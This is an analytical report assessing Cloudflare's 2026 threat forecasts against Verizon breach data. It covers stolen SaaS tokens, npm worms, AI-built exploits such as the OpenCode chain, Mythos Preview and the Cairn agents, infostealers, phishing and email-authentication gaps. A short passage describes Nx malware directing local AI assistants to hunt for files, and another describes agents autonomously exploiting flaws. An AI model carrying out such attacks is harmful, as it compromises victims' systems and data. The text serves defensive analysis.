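Older methods remained important in the same group of cases. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets with TruffleHog, the same free program that GRUB1 used. That search and a second one for GitHub tokens supplied the logins for most of the operator's confirmed break-ins.

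Attackers later used automated scripts to steal Salesforce customers' data through Klue, another service that connects to Salesforce. They extracted data over about 24 hours, at one point sending nearly a thousand queries within 15 minutes. OffSeq's *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* compares the theft to the Drift breach and does not attribute any of the attackers' work to AI.

### Worms in code libraries

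Some supply-chain attacks spread by themselves. Most programs contain packages of free code that developers download from public libraries, the largest of which for JavaScript is npm. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected hundreds of npm packages. When a developer installed one, the worm searched the developer's machine for passwords and tokens, again with TruffleHog. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used it to add itself to the developer's packages, which other developers then installed.

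This is industrialization in the sense of automation. The worm spread to new victims with almost no extra work from its makers because it copied itself, which doesn't require a language model. AI may have helped someone write the code, but that would have reduced only the one-time work of creating the worm.

A criminal group called TeamPCP carried out a series of supply-chain attacks in 2026. Its targets included Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run such scanners automatically where they keep the keys for building and publishing their programs, so a tampered scanner could steal those keys.

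The evidence that TeamPCP used AI is much weaker than in the BuddyBoss case. According to AI Power Ranking's *Did AI Write the Worm That Breached GitHub's Own House*, the group said Claude had helped write parts of its malware. No independent researcher has verified this, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate. The article treats the claim as credible because the group's tools were sophisticated and developed quickly, but skilled programmers could have done the same without AI.

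TeamPCP lowered the barrier to entry more directly by publishing the source code for a toolkit that steals credentials and plants malicious code in other people's packages. The toolkit is also named Shai-Hulud, but the shared name does not establish that TeamPCP made the 2025 worm. Datadog Security Labs examined the code, which matched malware that researchers had already seen in real attacks. Anyone can now copy and adapt it, much as criminals did with the Zeus malware after its source code leaked.

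### How many breaches involve a third party

Verizon's breach report supports Cloudflare's view that suppliers are a growing weakness. In the 2026 edition, 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from about 30% the previous year, a relative increase of 60%.

The Drift breach can account for only a small part of this. Even if Verizon had included all 700 potentially affected organizations as separate breaches, they would make up about 3% of the more than 22,000 in its data. "Involving a third party" covers much more than stolen integration tokens. In its 2024 edition, for example, Verizon also counted breaches in which attackers exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought. The figure therefore doesn't show how fast attacks like GRUB1's are growing, and it doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

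### Would Cloudflare's advice have stopped these attacks?

Cloudflare recommends that companies audit all their SaaS integrations immediately and give each one only the permissions it needs. It singles out tokens for Salesforce, Slack and GitHub that can both read and change data. The theft from Cloudflare shows why this is sound advice. A chatbot that passes on messages from website visitors has no obvious need to read years of support correspondence. If the Drift token had not allowed access to those cases, GRUB1 could not have used it to export them.

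Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a stolen token but doesn't eliminate it. Drift had to handle contact details to work, so a thief with even a well-restricted token could have taken some of them. An audit would not have revealed the breach, because the integration was genuine and the company had approved it.

Restricting the internet addresses a token works from might have done more. Salesloft told its customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. GRUB1 connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from rented servers outside that set, so a rule accepting the token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those connections. GRUB1 might then have sent its requests from inside Drift's own systems, but that would have been harder to do and easier for Salesloft to notice. Cloudflare recommended address restrictions in its 2025 post, but the advice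 on integrations in its 2026 report doesn't mention them.

Some of Cloudflare's other measures from 2025 would have helped less here. It began replacing the keys of services connected to Salesforce every week, but GRUB1 needed less than five days. Replacing a key also helps little while the attacker still has access to the systems of the supplier that receives the new one. Alerts about large exports would probably have come too late to stop one that took three minutes, but an alert about the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare more than four days to react.

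A simpler precaution is to keep secrets out of support cases. After the breach, Cloudflare wrote programs to search the stolen text for its access tokens. Running such a search regularly and cancelling any tokens it finds would leave less for a thief to use.

Auditing integrations does not protect a site from a tampered update that arrives through the official channel, as BuddyBoss's did. The tampered versions apparently went out on 17 March and researchers discovered them on 19 March, so a site that waited a week to install new releases would have avoided them. But the same delay is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

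The weakest recommendation is the one about AI. Cloudflare advises companies to control how employees use language models "to prevent AI-assisted navigation by attackers", by screening what they type into chatbots and running AI tools in isolated browsers. An attacker who uses a model to understand Salesforce does so from their own account or one stolen elsewhere, so those prompts don't pass through the victim's filter. Screening may stop employees from pasting passwords into a chatbot, where a thief could find them, but it would not have hindered GRUB1 once it had Drift's token.

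Attackers do sometimes use the victim's own AI tools. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for software developers, looked for AI assistants on infected machines and instructed them to search for valuable files. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the instructions were not very effective and often failed. Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026) describes a worm that planted files in Microsoft's code repositories in June 2026. The files stole credentials when a developer opened the code in certain programs, including the AI coding assistants Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but also VS Code, an ordinary code editor. Assistants like these run on the developer's machine, so isolating a browser doesn't protect them.

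Coding assistants resemble integrations because they can often read and change a company's code without asking each time. In another 2026 attack, on four of SAP's code packages, the attacker inserted malicious changes through a coding assistant's existing connection to GitHub. Cloudflare's advice to limit permissions would be more useful against this kind of attack than its advice to screen prompts. Companies also need to protect the keys to their AI accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole one and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

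## Using AI to find and exploit software flaws

GRUB1 got into Salesforce with stolen tokens, so it didn't have to exploit a software flaw. Attackers without a token or password often look for one, and Verizon found that exploiting flaws had become the most common way for a breach to begin. In its 2026 report, Cloudflare forecasts that language models will make flaws cheap to find and exploit. In one passage it writes as if this had already happened, claiming that the cost of finding and weaponizing them "has been effectively commoditized".

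### From a bug to a working exploit

Most bugs are only a nuisance. To exploit a bug, an attacker has to reach it from outside, work out what it makes possible, and get past the defences around it. A single bug often lets an attacker do only a little, such as read a small part of memory or overwrite one value, so attackers combine several. Linux, for example, places its core code at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. The attacker can find out by using a second bug that leaks memory addresses.

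Fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, has for years been the main automated method of finding bugs. It works poorly on logic errors, such as a login page that visitors can skip, because nothing crashes. A language model can read the code, infer what the programmer meant it to do, and look for places where it does something else. It can also write a test for a suspected flaw, run it, read the error and try again.

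A flaw is easier to find and exploit once the software's maker has published a fix, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was. Many organizations install fixes late, so an exploit for a known flaw can stay useful for months.

### The OpenCode chain

Cloudflare supports its forecast with one case. OpenCode is a free AI agent that writes and edits code. It runs on the programmer's own computer, and the programmer can use it through a page in a web browser. In December 2025 Cloudflare's product security team had OpenCode examine its own code, and found three weaknesses:

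- The page could start any program on the computer.
- The page displayed the model's answers without removing scripts hidden in them, so a script in an answer would run.
- A link to the page could make it load a chat from another server.

Each flaw is of limited use alone. Browsers normally stop one website from controlling another's page, so an outside website couldn't use the page to start programs. An attacker would have to control what the model wrote to exploit the unfiltered answers. The link would only show the programmer someone else's chat.

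Together they let a malicious website run programs on the programmer's computer. The website opens OpenCode's page through a link that points to the attacker's server. The page loads a fake chat from that server, with a script in one of the answers. Because the script runs inside OpenCode's own page, the browser lets it start programs.

The US government's entry on the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2026-22813 Detail* (2026), lists version 1.1.10 as the fix and gives GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which uses the newest version of the standard scale. *CVE-2026-22813*, an entry by Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, gives 6.1 on an older version. The lower score is based on slight damage, apparently from the script alone. The higher score is based on full control of the computer, and most of the danger comes from combining the script with a way to gain that control.

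The case is good evidence that defenders can find a serious chain of weaknesses with a tool that programmers already use. It is less clear how much money and work this takes, because Cloudflare doesn't report what the search cost, how much its staff guided the agent or how many false leads they discarded. Cloudflare contrasts AI with the "larger computer farms" that fuzzing needed, but fuzzing looks for crashes, and none of these weaknesses causes one. OpenCode was also a fairly easy target because, according to NIST, it lacked two standard protections against injected scripts.

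Cloudflare's later experience suggests that a thorough search takes more than an ordinary coding agent. In the May 2026 post *Project Glasswing*, Cloudflare's security team estimates that one session with such an agent usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line program. The team got better results from a purpose-built system that typically ran about 50 agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one place, while separate agents tried to disprove the findings.

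The OpenCode case also doesn't show that criminals were doing this in 2025. Cloudflare's staff found the flaw and reported it to the developer. The day after NIST published its entry on the flaw, the record in the main public catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22813*, listed demonstration code but no attacks. Cloudflare adds that people who find such flaws could also sell them to criminals, which is true but isn't evidence that anyone had.

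### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Five weeks after Cloudflare's report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release. Tests of the model provide much stronger evidence for the forecast. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method in which researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model then searched the most promising files, and another copy checked their reports.

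The largest improvement was in building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs scripts, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. With no human help after the initial request, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for exploits of this kind in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

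Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

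The model could also exploit known flaws. From a list of 100 that researchers had reported in Linux in 2024 and 2025, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Attackers could use this ability against anyone who is slow to install a fix.

Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits gave full control only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues expect that defences that only make an attack tedious will weaken, since a model doesn't tire, and that those that put up a hard barrier will keep their value.

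Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes Anthropic's account, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticizes the company for withholding the details. Cloudflare's tests on more than 50 of its own code repositories partly support this criticism of Mythos. Other leading models found many of the same bugs, but they tended to stop before combining them into a working attack. Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs that would normally sit in a backlog into a serious exploit. Cloudflare had early access through Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its finding is less flattering to Mythos than Anthropic's publicity was. The finding is also consistent with *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which names the model's skill at building exploits as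 a main reason for restricting it.

### Attackers' use of AI-written exploits

Evidence from real attacks came more slowly. In February 2026, *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) described an attack on a decoy computer run by Bill and Jones's employer, the security company Darktrace. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software, lets an outsider run commands on the server. The attacker's program searched the internet for vulnerable servers and made them mine cryptocurrency.

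Bill and Jones infer that a language model wrote the program because it contained unusually thorough explanatory comments and the label "Educational/Research Purpose Only", and an AI-text detector judged it likely to be machine-written. This evidence is suggestive, but people also put such labels on hacking tools. The further claim that a single session with a model was enough has no visible support. Attackers also didn't need AI to discover React2Shell, which Cloudflare had already seen them exploiting in December 2025.

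The program infected 91 machines and had earned about £5, at a rate of £1.33 a day, or about one and a half pence per machine per day. AI may have let someone with little skill write the program, but the case is a poor example of a highly effective attack.

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a more serious case, in which a criminal group used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. The flaw let an attacker bypass multi-factor authentication. It came from a wrong assumption about what to trust, a kind of logic error that HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* says older automated tools can miss. The criminals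 planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably got in the way. Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a fix.

By November, attackers were handing more of the work to AI. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google found a framework of AI agents that turned flaws into exploits by itself and used them in real attacks. Fixes for these flaws already existed, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The framework therefore did in real attacks what Mythos Preview had done with known Linux flaws in the laboratory.

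The clearest case of AI both discovering and exploiting a flaw involves MONAI Label, a program for working with medical images. Amazon uncovered the attacks, which targeted universities. The attackers ran their agents with Cairn, a free framework for testing a system's security by attacking it. After failing to break in for a day, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label (Zorz, 2026, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*) and used it to take complete control of a university's server. They did this without human guidance, according to *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026).

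The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that defenders still had no fix to install when the attack became public. Version 0.8.6 had fixed the flaw by 25 November, according to Bailey's *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (2026). MONAI Label is a specialist program and probably an easier target than Firefox or Linux. The suspected attackers had links to China, so they weren't necessarily the unskilled individuals in Cloudflare's forecast, although anyone can download Cairn.

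AI's role in a third November case is less certain. Kovacs (2026), in *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks*, reports on thefts through flaws in a business communications product. The attackers were exploiting the flaws before the product's maker had warned its customers, and the consulting firm Accenture thinks AI probably helped them.

### AI or slow patching?

Verizon's data shows organizations falling behind on fixing software flaws. The data tracks flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as catalogued by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

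| Known exploited flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organizations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number facing each organization | 11 | 16 |
| Share of instances still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Share of instances fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 17% | 12% |

An instance is one occurrence of a flaw on a system, so a single flaw can account for thousands of instances. The last two rows come from a separate collection of more than a billion scanning records.

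Verizon's analysts attribute the decline mainly to volume. Their records contained 527 million instances for 2025, up from 296 million for 2024, from a similar number of organizations. Defenders fixed 30% more instances before CISA's listing than the year before, but still fell behind. Even in good years, 60% to 70% of instances remained open after a week, which the analysts suggest may be close to a practical limit.

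Slow patching can explain much of the rise in exploitation without AI. Verizon found that 80% of the flaws attackers exploit almost every day had entered the public catalogue before 2024, so nobody needed a language model to discover them. The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025, and several months later Anthropic's Opus 4.6 still failed almost every time it tried to build an exploit by itself.

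A model that can't finish an exploit alone may still help a person finish one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an outside security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. When Anthropic classified how attackers had misused its models between March 2025 and February 2026, 32% of the techniques for initial access involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Verizon calls this finding concerning, but across all stages of an attack, most of the help attackers sought was with techniques that malware already used.

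The two explanations also reinforce each other, because slow patching is much more dangerous when exploits come quickly. A system is exposed from when an exploit exists until its owner installs the fix. Suppose that attackers need 30 days after a fix appears to build an exploit. An organization that takes 32 days to install the fix is exposed for two days, and one that takes 43 is exposed for 13. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in one day, those periods grow to 31 and 42 days. The 30-day and one-day figures are invented for illustration.

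To separate AI's effect from that of the growing backlog, researchers would need to measure the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation in the same way before and after attackers adopted AI. Verizon's patching figures measure only how long defenders take. Individual cases are a poor substitute. In the MiCollab attacks, for example, the time was negative because exploitation came before the maker's warning. The backlog is the better-supported explanation for the period that Verizon covers. AI's role is easier to demonstrate in 2026, when agents were building exploits in real attacks.

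### Restricted access and the flood of patches

Anthropic started *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) on 7 April to give defenders a head start. It gave Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations, announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). On 6 October it moved to three levels of access for approved security professionals, covering newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

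Anthropic (2026) reported the first results in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*. It and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

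Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them, particularly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 91% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62% to be as severe as the model had rated them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

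Schneier on Security finds it "weird" that maintainers had patched so few flaws. Anthropic offers the plausible explanation that most of the reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were already overloaded. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of a new Anthropic security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

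Each fix then becomes work for everyone who uses the software. A single Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. The fixes should make software safer in the long run, but each published fix also shows attackers where to look. The growing number of patches therefore puts more pressure on organizations that, by Verizon's figures, were already unable to keep up.

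Restricting Mythos could only delay attackers' access to a model this capable. Anthropic wrote in May that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The MONAI Label attack happened six months later.

### Defending when patches come too slowly

Some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw being published. Cloudflare's security team thinks speed alone will fail, because checking that a fix doesn't break anything can take a day. When the team let a model write its own fixes, a few repaired the original bug but quietly broke something else.

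The team recommends designing systems so that a flaw does less harm before it is fixed. Filters in front of a program can block attacks from reaching the flaw, and separating the program's parts can stop an intruder in one part from controlling the others. Cloudflare sells such filters, but the advice is sound. The company's March threat report gives less guidance. None of its seven recommendations is about patching, although one advises keeping supporting services separate.

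The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes a related tool, Shirudo, which OpenAI and Cisco released in November. The free software uses AI-generated shields to block particular exploits on Linux machines without shutting down the services they run. The shields could give administrators time to test a proper fix, but they wouldn't help against a flaw only the attacker knows about unless an existing shield happened to cover it.

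Verizon's analysts suggest that organizations that can't fix every flaw start with those that attackers have exploited recently. In six years of data, the chance that a flaw would be exploited again fell by about half after 30 days without exploitation and kept falling. The analysts warn that this pattern may depend on attackers having limited time to develop exploits and scan for victims, a limit that AI could remove. They also advise keeping a list of all systems that face the internet and having as few of them as possible.

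### Has finding exploits become cheap?

The best evidence on price comes from November 2026. OpenAI built an automated system that reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them in 30 hours, at a cost of $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That is about $1,270 per exploit:

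$1,200,000 / 948 ≈ $1,270

These exploits give full control to someone who already has limited access to a machine, so an attacker would still need another way to get in. Finding an unknown flaw probably costs more than exploiting a known one, as the $20,000 search of OpenBSD suggests, but an ordinary criminal group could afford either sum. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

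Cloudflare's forecast about cost has therefore held, and sooner than its evidence suggested. Cloudflare's claim that the change had already happened was premature in March, when Anthropic's best public evidence was a model that succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The forecast that unskilled attackers would benefit most has weaker support so far. The attacker who probably lacked skill earned £5, the criminals in Google's case spoiled their own exploit, and suspected Chinese operators made the most capable use of AI.

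## Stolen logins, phishing and automated login attempts

An attacker who has no exploit can still log in with someone else's password or session token. In its blog post, Cloudflare asks why anyone would use an expensive zero-day when a stolen session token gives a better return. It went further in the headline of its press release, announcing that state hackers and criminals had shifted from "breaking in" to "logging in". But in Verizon's data on successful breaches from almost the same months, entry through software flaws rose and entry with stolen logins fell. Cloudflare is therefore probably wrong about the shift, but it is right about the importance of stolen logins, which are still very common in the later stages of a breach.

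### How thieves capture a session

Attackers often trick people into installing malware themselves. Verizon describes fake download pages for well-known programs and a newer trick called ClickFix, in which attackers disguise a web page as a bot test and get visitors to paste a command into their computer that downloads the malware. If the malware is an infostealer, it sends the browser's saved passwords and session tokens to its operator.

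LummaC2's operators rented customized copies of the infostealer to criminals, along with a dashboard for managing what it stole. In May 2025 Cloudflare joined an international operation against LummaC2. Cloudflare acted against the accounts behind the infostealer's infrastructure and put warning pages in front of the domains that infected computers connected to, with a check meant to stop the malware from getting past them. By the time of its report, Cloudflare was tracking new infostealers competing for LummaC2's customers.

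Phishing services such as RaccoonO365 obtain a session token without infecting the victim's computer:

1. The victim follows a link in an email to an imitation of the Microsoft login page.
2. The page passes everything the victim types, including the code from a phone, to the real Microsoft site.
3. The real site accepts the login and sends back a session token.
4. The fake page keeps a copy of the token, which the attacker uses to enter the account.

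According to Cloudflare, these services promise that every message will reach the inbox. They send mail through home internet connections with clean reputations, and their pages disable the browser tools researchers use to inspect them, both of which can be done without a language model.

Cloudflare probably overstates the problem when it concludes that token theft is "neutralizing" MFA. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that three ways around MFA appeared in only 4% of breaches: relaying a login through a fake page, extracting passwords from a compromised system, and hijacking a phone number. In a separate set of Microsoft 365 security logs, token theft was the most common way of attacking MFA, at 31% of such attacks. But many thieves never face MFA. In one dataset in Verizon's 2026 edition, 37% of organizations had an administrator account without MFA on a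 rented cloud system.

### The trade in stolen logins

Infostealer operators sell the data they steal in bulk, as "logs". Access brokers buy the logs, test which logins still work and, as SecurityWeek explains, sort them for resale. A ransomware group can then buy a working login to a particular company instead of having to break in. Cloudflare gives the example of HellCat, which breached Jaguar Land Rover and the telecommunications company Telefónica in early 2025. The group used logins from infostealer logs to get into Jira, a project-tracking program.

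Access is cheap. In the brokers' offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. In 2025, 69% of victims paid no ransom, and the rest paid a median of $139,875, about 200 times the price of an ordinary account.

It is harder to establish how much ransomware starts this way, and Cloudflare makes a serious mistake here. It claims that 54% of all ransomware attacks in 2025 "traced back to infostealer-enabled credential theft", citing Verizon's 2025 edition. Verizon's analysts had searched infostealer logs and criminal marketplaces for the internet domains of victims that ransomware groups named in 2024. They found the domains of 54% of the victims, and company email addresses for 40%. They did not trace any attacks back to infostealers, and concluded only that the stolen logins "could have been leveraged" in the attacks.

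A company's domain can appear in a log for reasons that are harmless to the company. If an infostealer infects a shopper's home computer, the log may contain the shopper's login to a retailer's website, but that login doesn't give access to the retailer's internal network. Cloudflare also changed the year of the finding from 2024 to 2025 and applied it to all attacks instead of named victims. In the same Verizon edition, stolen credentials, exploited flaws and phishing together account for around 42% of ransomware breaches, so infostealers alone could hardly account for 54%.

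In the 2026 edition, Verizon looked at the timing. It found that 27% of ransomware victims had no known leak of login details within the year. Among the rest, half had a leak in the 95 days before the ransomware group named them. This looks suggestive, but leaks are so common that many would fall in that period by chance. Small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, and larger ones about 20. If seven leaks fell at random through the year, the chance of at least one in any given 95 days would be:

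1 − (270 / 365)⁷ ≈ 88%

Real leaks probably come in clusters, which would lower that chance. HellCat shows that a leak can lead to an attack, but neither of Verizon's figures shows how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare the victims with similar companies that escaped ransomware.

### What the login figures count

Cloudflare reports that bots make 94% of all login attempts on its network. Many of these bots try passwords stolen from one website on thousands of others, a technique called credential stuffing. It works because people reuse passwords.

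The 94% is the share of login attempts made by bots, or about 16 bot attempts for every human one. A single program could produce that ratio by trying 16,000 stolen passwords while a thousand customers log in once each. The figure is good evidence that trying passwords takes little effort, but not that it often succeeds. It is also weak evidence about AI, because an ordinary script can make these attempts.

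Cloudflare's other login figure is that 63% of human logins involve credentials already exposed elsewhere. Most of these people are presumably logging in to their own accounts with a password that has leaked somewhere, so the figure doesn't measure attacks. Cloudflare describes the figure inconsistently. In its blog post, it calls the figure a share of "all logins" over the past three months, which would include logins by bots.

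An earlier study, *Password reuse is rampant*, shows how the company has produced such figures. Radwan and Zejnilovic analysed logins from September to November 2024 at websites on Cloudflare's free plan and compared scrambled versions of the passwords with a database of more than 15 billion leaked records. The passwords matched in 41% of successful human logins and 52% of all login requests. The analysis considered only passwords, so someone with a common password could count as exposed just because a stranger's identical password had leaked.

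The 41% and 63% figures, from little more than a year apart, may not be comparable, because Cloudflare doesn't say whether the newer one uses the same kinds of website, the same database or the same definition of a login. A longer list of leaked passwords would raise the share even if nobody's habits changed. The 94% isn't comparable with the earlier study's 95% either, because the 95% covered only attempts with leaked passwords.

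Radwan and Zejnilovic also report that 76% of login attempts with leaked passwords succeed on WordPress sites, and that bots make nearly half of the successful ones. The 76% is probably much too high. They counted a login as successful if the website returned the status code 200, but WordPress's standard login page also returns 200 for a wrong password, because it shows the form again. A correct password normally produces a redirect code instead. Unless the researchers corrected for this, many of the logins they counted as successful actually failed, and the 41% could be unreliable for the same reason.

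### Breaking in or logging in?

Verizon records the first known step of each breach, leaving out employees' errors and misuse.

| First step of the breach | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Using stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | not listed | 6% |

Pretexting means manipulating someone with an invented story in a live exchange, such as by phoning a help desk to ask for a password reset. Verizon added it to the list in 2026, and the new category includes some cases that would previously have counted as stolen credentials. Without it, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%, still six percentage points lower than the year before.

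One could defend Cloudflare's headline by adding phishing and pretexting to stolen credentials, since both often lead to a stolen login. "Logging in" would then have led software flaws by 38% to 20% in the first year and by 35% to 31% in the second, so its lead would have shrunk from 18 points to 4. This count favors the headline, because some phishing emails deliver malware without asking for a password.

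The headline better describes what happens after attackers get in. When Verizon counts every stage, stolen credentials appear in 39% of breaches and are still the leading method. Attackers who enter through a flaw often collect passwords inside the network and use them to reach other machines. Access brokers blur the distinction further when they break in through a flaw and sell the access to customers, who only have to use it. Some of the access on sale in Verizon's data came from well-known flaws in Microsoft's email server, and most of those offers appeared two to three years after the flaws became public.

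That explains why stolen logins matter so much, but it doesn't show that attackers have shifted towards them. Verizon, using a slightly different count that includes all types of breach, found that the use of stolen credentials held steady at 36% while the exploitation of flaws rose from 18% to 32%.

Cloudflare's login figures can't refute this result, because they count attempts. Cloudflare also doesn't compare the number of successful entries from one year to the next. Its press release describes attackers as "continuing" to target old weak spots such as email in order to log in, which sounds more like an established practice than a new one.

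Verizon's trend has weaknesses too. A single campaign that exploits one flaw against hundreds of organizations can raise exploitation's share, and the 2026 edition included more bulk data from such campaigns. Investigators also can't always tell where a stolen login came from. These problems may exaggerate the rise in exploitation, but they would have to be severe to hide a real shift towards using stolen logins.

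### Why forged email gets through

Many stolen logins begin with an email that seems to come from a colleague or a supplier. The owner of an internet domain can make such forgeries easier to detect by publishing a list of the servers allowed to send the domain's mail (SPF) and by having those servers add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). A third system, DMARC, checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender's address that the reader sees. It also lets the owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails.

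The blind spot appears when a company routes incoming mail through an outside filtering service, called a gateway, before it reaches the company's own mail server. To that server, every message seems to come from the gateway. An SPF check there would look for the gateway on the original sender's list and reject legitimate and forged mail alike. Some companies therefore set the server to trust whatever the gateway delivers. If the gateway lets a forgery through, the server accepts it too, and may even treat it as internal mail. A company can close the gap by making the gateway enforce the checks, or by having its own server look up the address that handed the message to the gateway.

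Cloudflare supports this finding with results from 450 million emails. Nearly 43% failed SPF, more than 44% had no valid DKIM signature, and 46% failed DMARC. These figures don't show how many messages passed through a badly configured gateway, and a failed check doesn't prove forgery. A genuine newsletter can fail because its sender never set up the checks properly, and forwarding can break SPF.

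Passing the checks doesn't prove that an email is honest either. A phisher can register a new domain and configure it correctly. Cloudflare notes elsewhere in the report that attackers also send phishing emails through legitimate bulk-mail services that many filters trust. The 46% is better evidence of how inconsistently organizations use the checks. If anything close to that share of honest mail fails, a company can't reject every email that fails without losing messages it needs.

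Cloudflare also makes careless technical errors. It calls SPF the "Security Policy Framework" instead of the "Sender Policy Framework" and lists an SPF setting under DMARC, which could confuse an administrator trying to follow the advice.

### Payment fraud by email

Some fraudsters use email to get a payment directly. In business email compromise, they imitate or break into a supplier's account and send one of its customers a false invoice. The customer may not notice until the real invoice arrives. The hardest version to detect is thread hijacking, in which the fraudster joins an existing conversation. If the message comes from the supplier's real account, it passes every check on the sender.

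Cloudflare's analysts identified attempted thefts worth $123,455,786 in 2025. The requests ranged from $450 to about $5.6 million, with a median of $48,950 and a mean of $49,224.80. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of attempts, but it follows from the total and the mean:

$123,455,786 / $49,224.80 ≈ 2,508

That is about seven a day, which is very few for a company that screens hundreds of millions of emails. The total probably includes only cases that analysts examined and in which the fraudster named a sum, so it is a poor estimate of how much fraud Cloudflare's customers face.

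Cloudflare thinks fraudsters choose amounts small enough to avoid approval by senior managers. The most common request was $49,860, which would fit an approval limit of $50,000. But the same amount could also recur because a few gangs were reusing a template.

The amounts are realistic. Verizon, using FBI data for 2024 from about 19,000 complaints, puts the median loss from this kind of fraud at around $50,000. The FBI data shows that victims transferred more than $6.3 billion in all. Cloudflare's total is about 2% of that, and it counts attempts rather than money that victims sent.

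### Where AI comes in

The most obvious use of AI in phishing is writing the messages. Cloudflare argues that people who couldn't write a convincing phishing email can now produce many of them with a language model. Verizon reports that the share of malicious emails containing AI-generated text doubled in two years, and Tenable (2025) reports that it rose from about 5% to 10%. Verizon also analysed Anthropic's records of misuse for its 2026 edition and found that phishing made up 44% of the initial access techniques for which attackers used AI.

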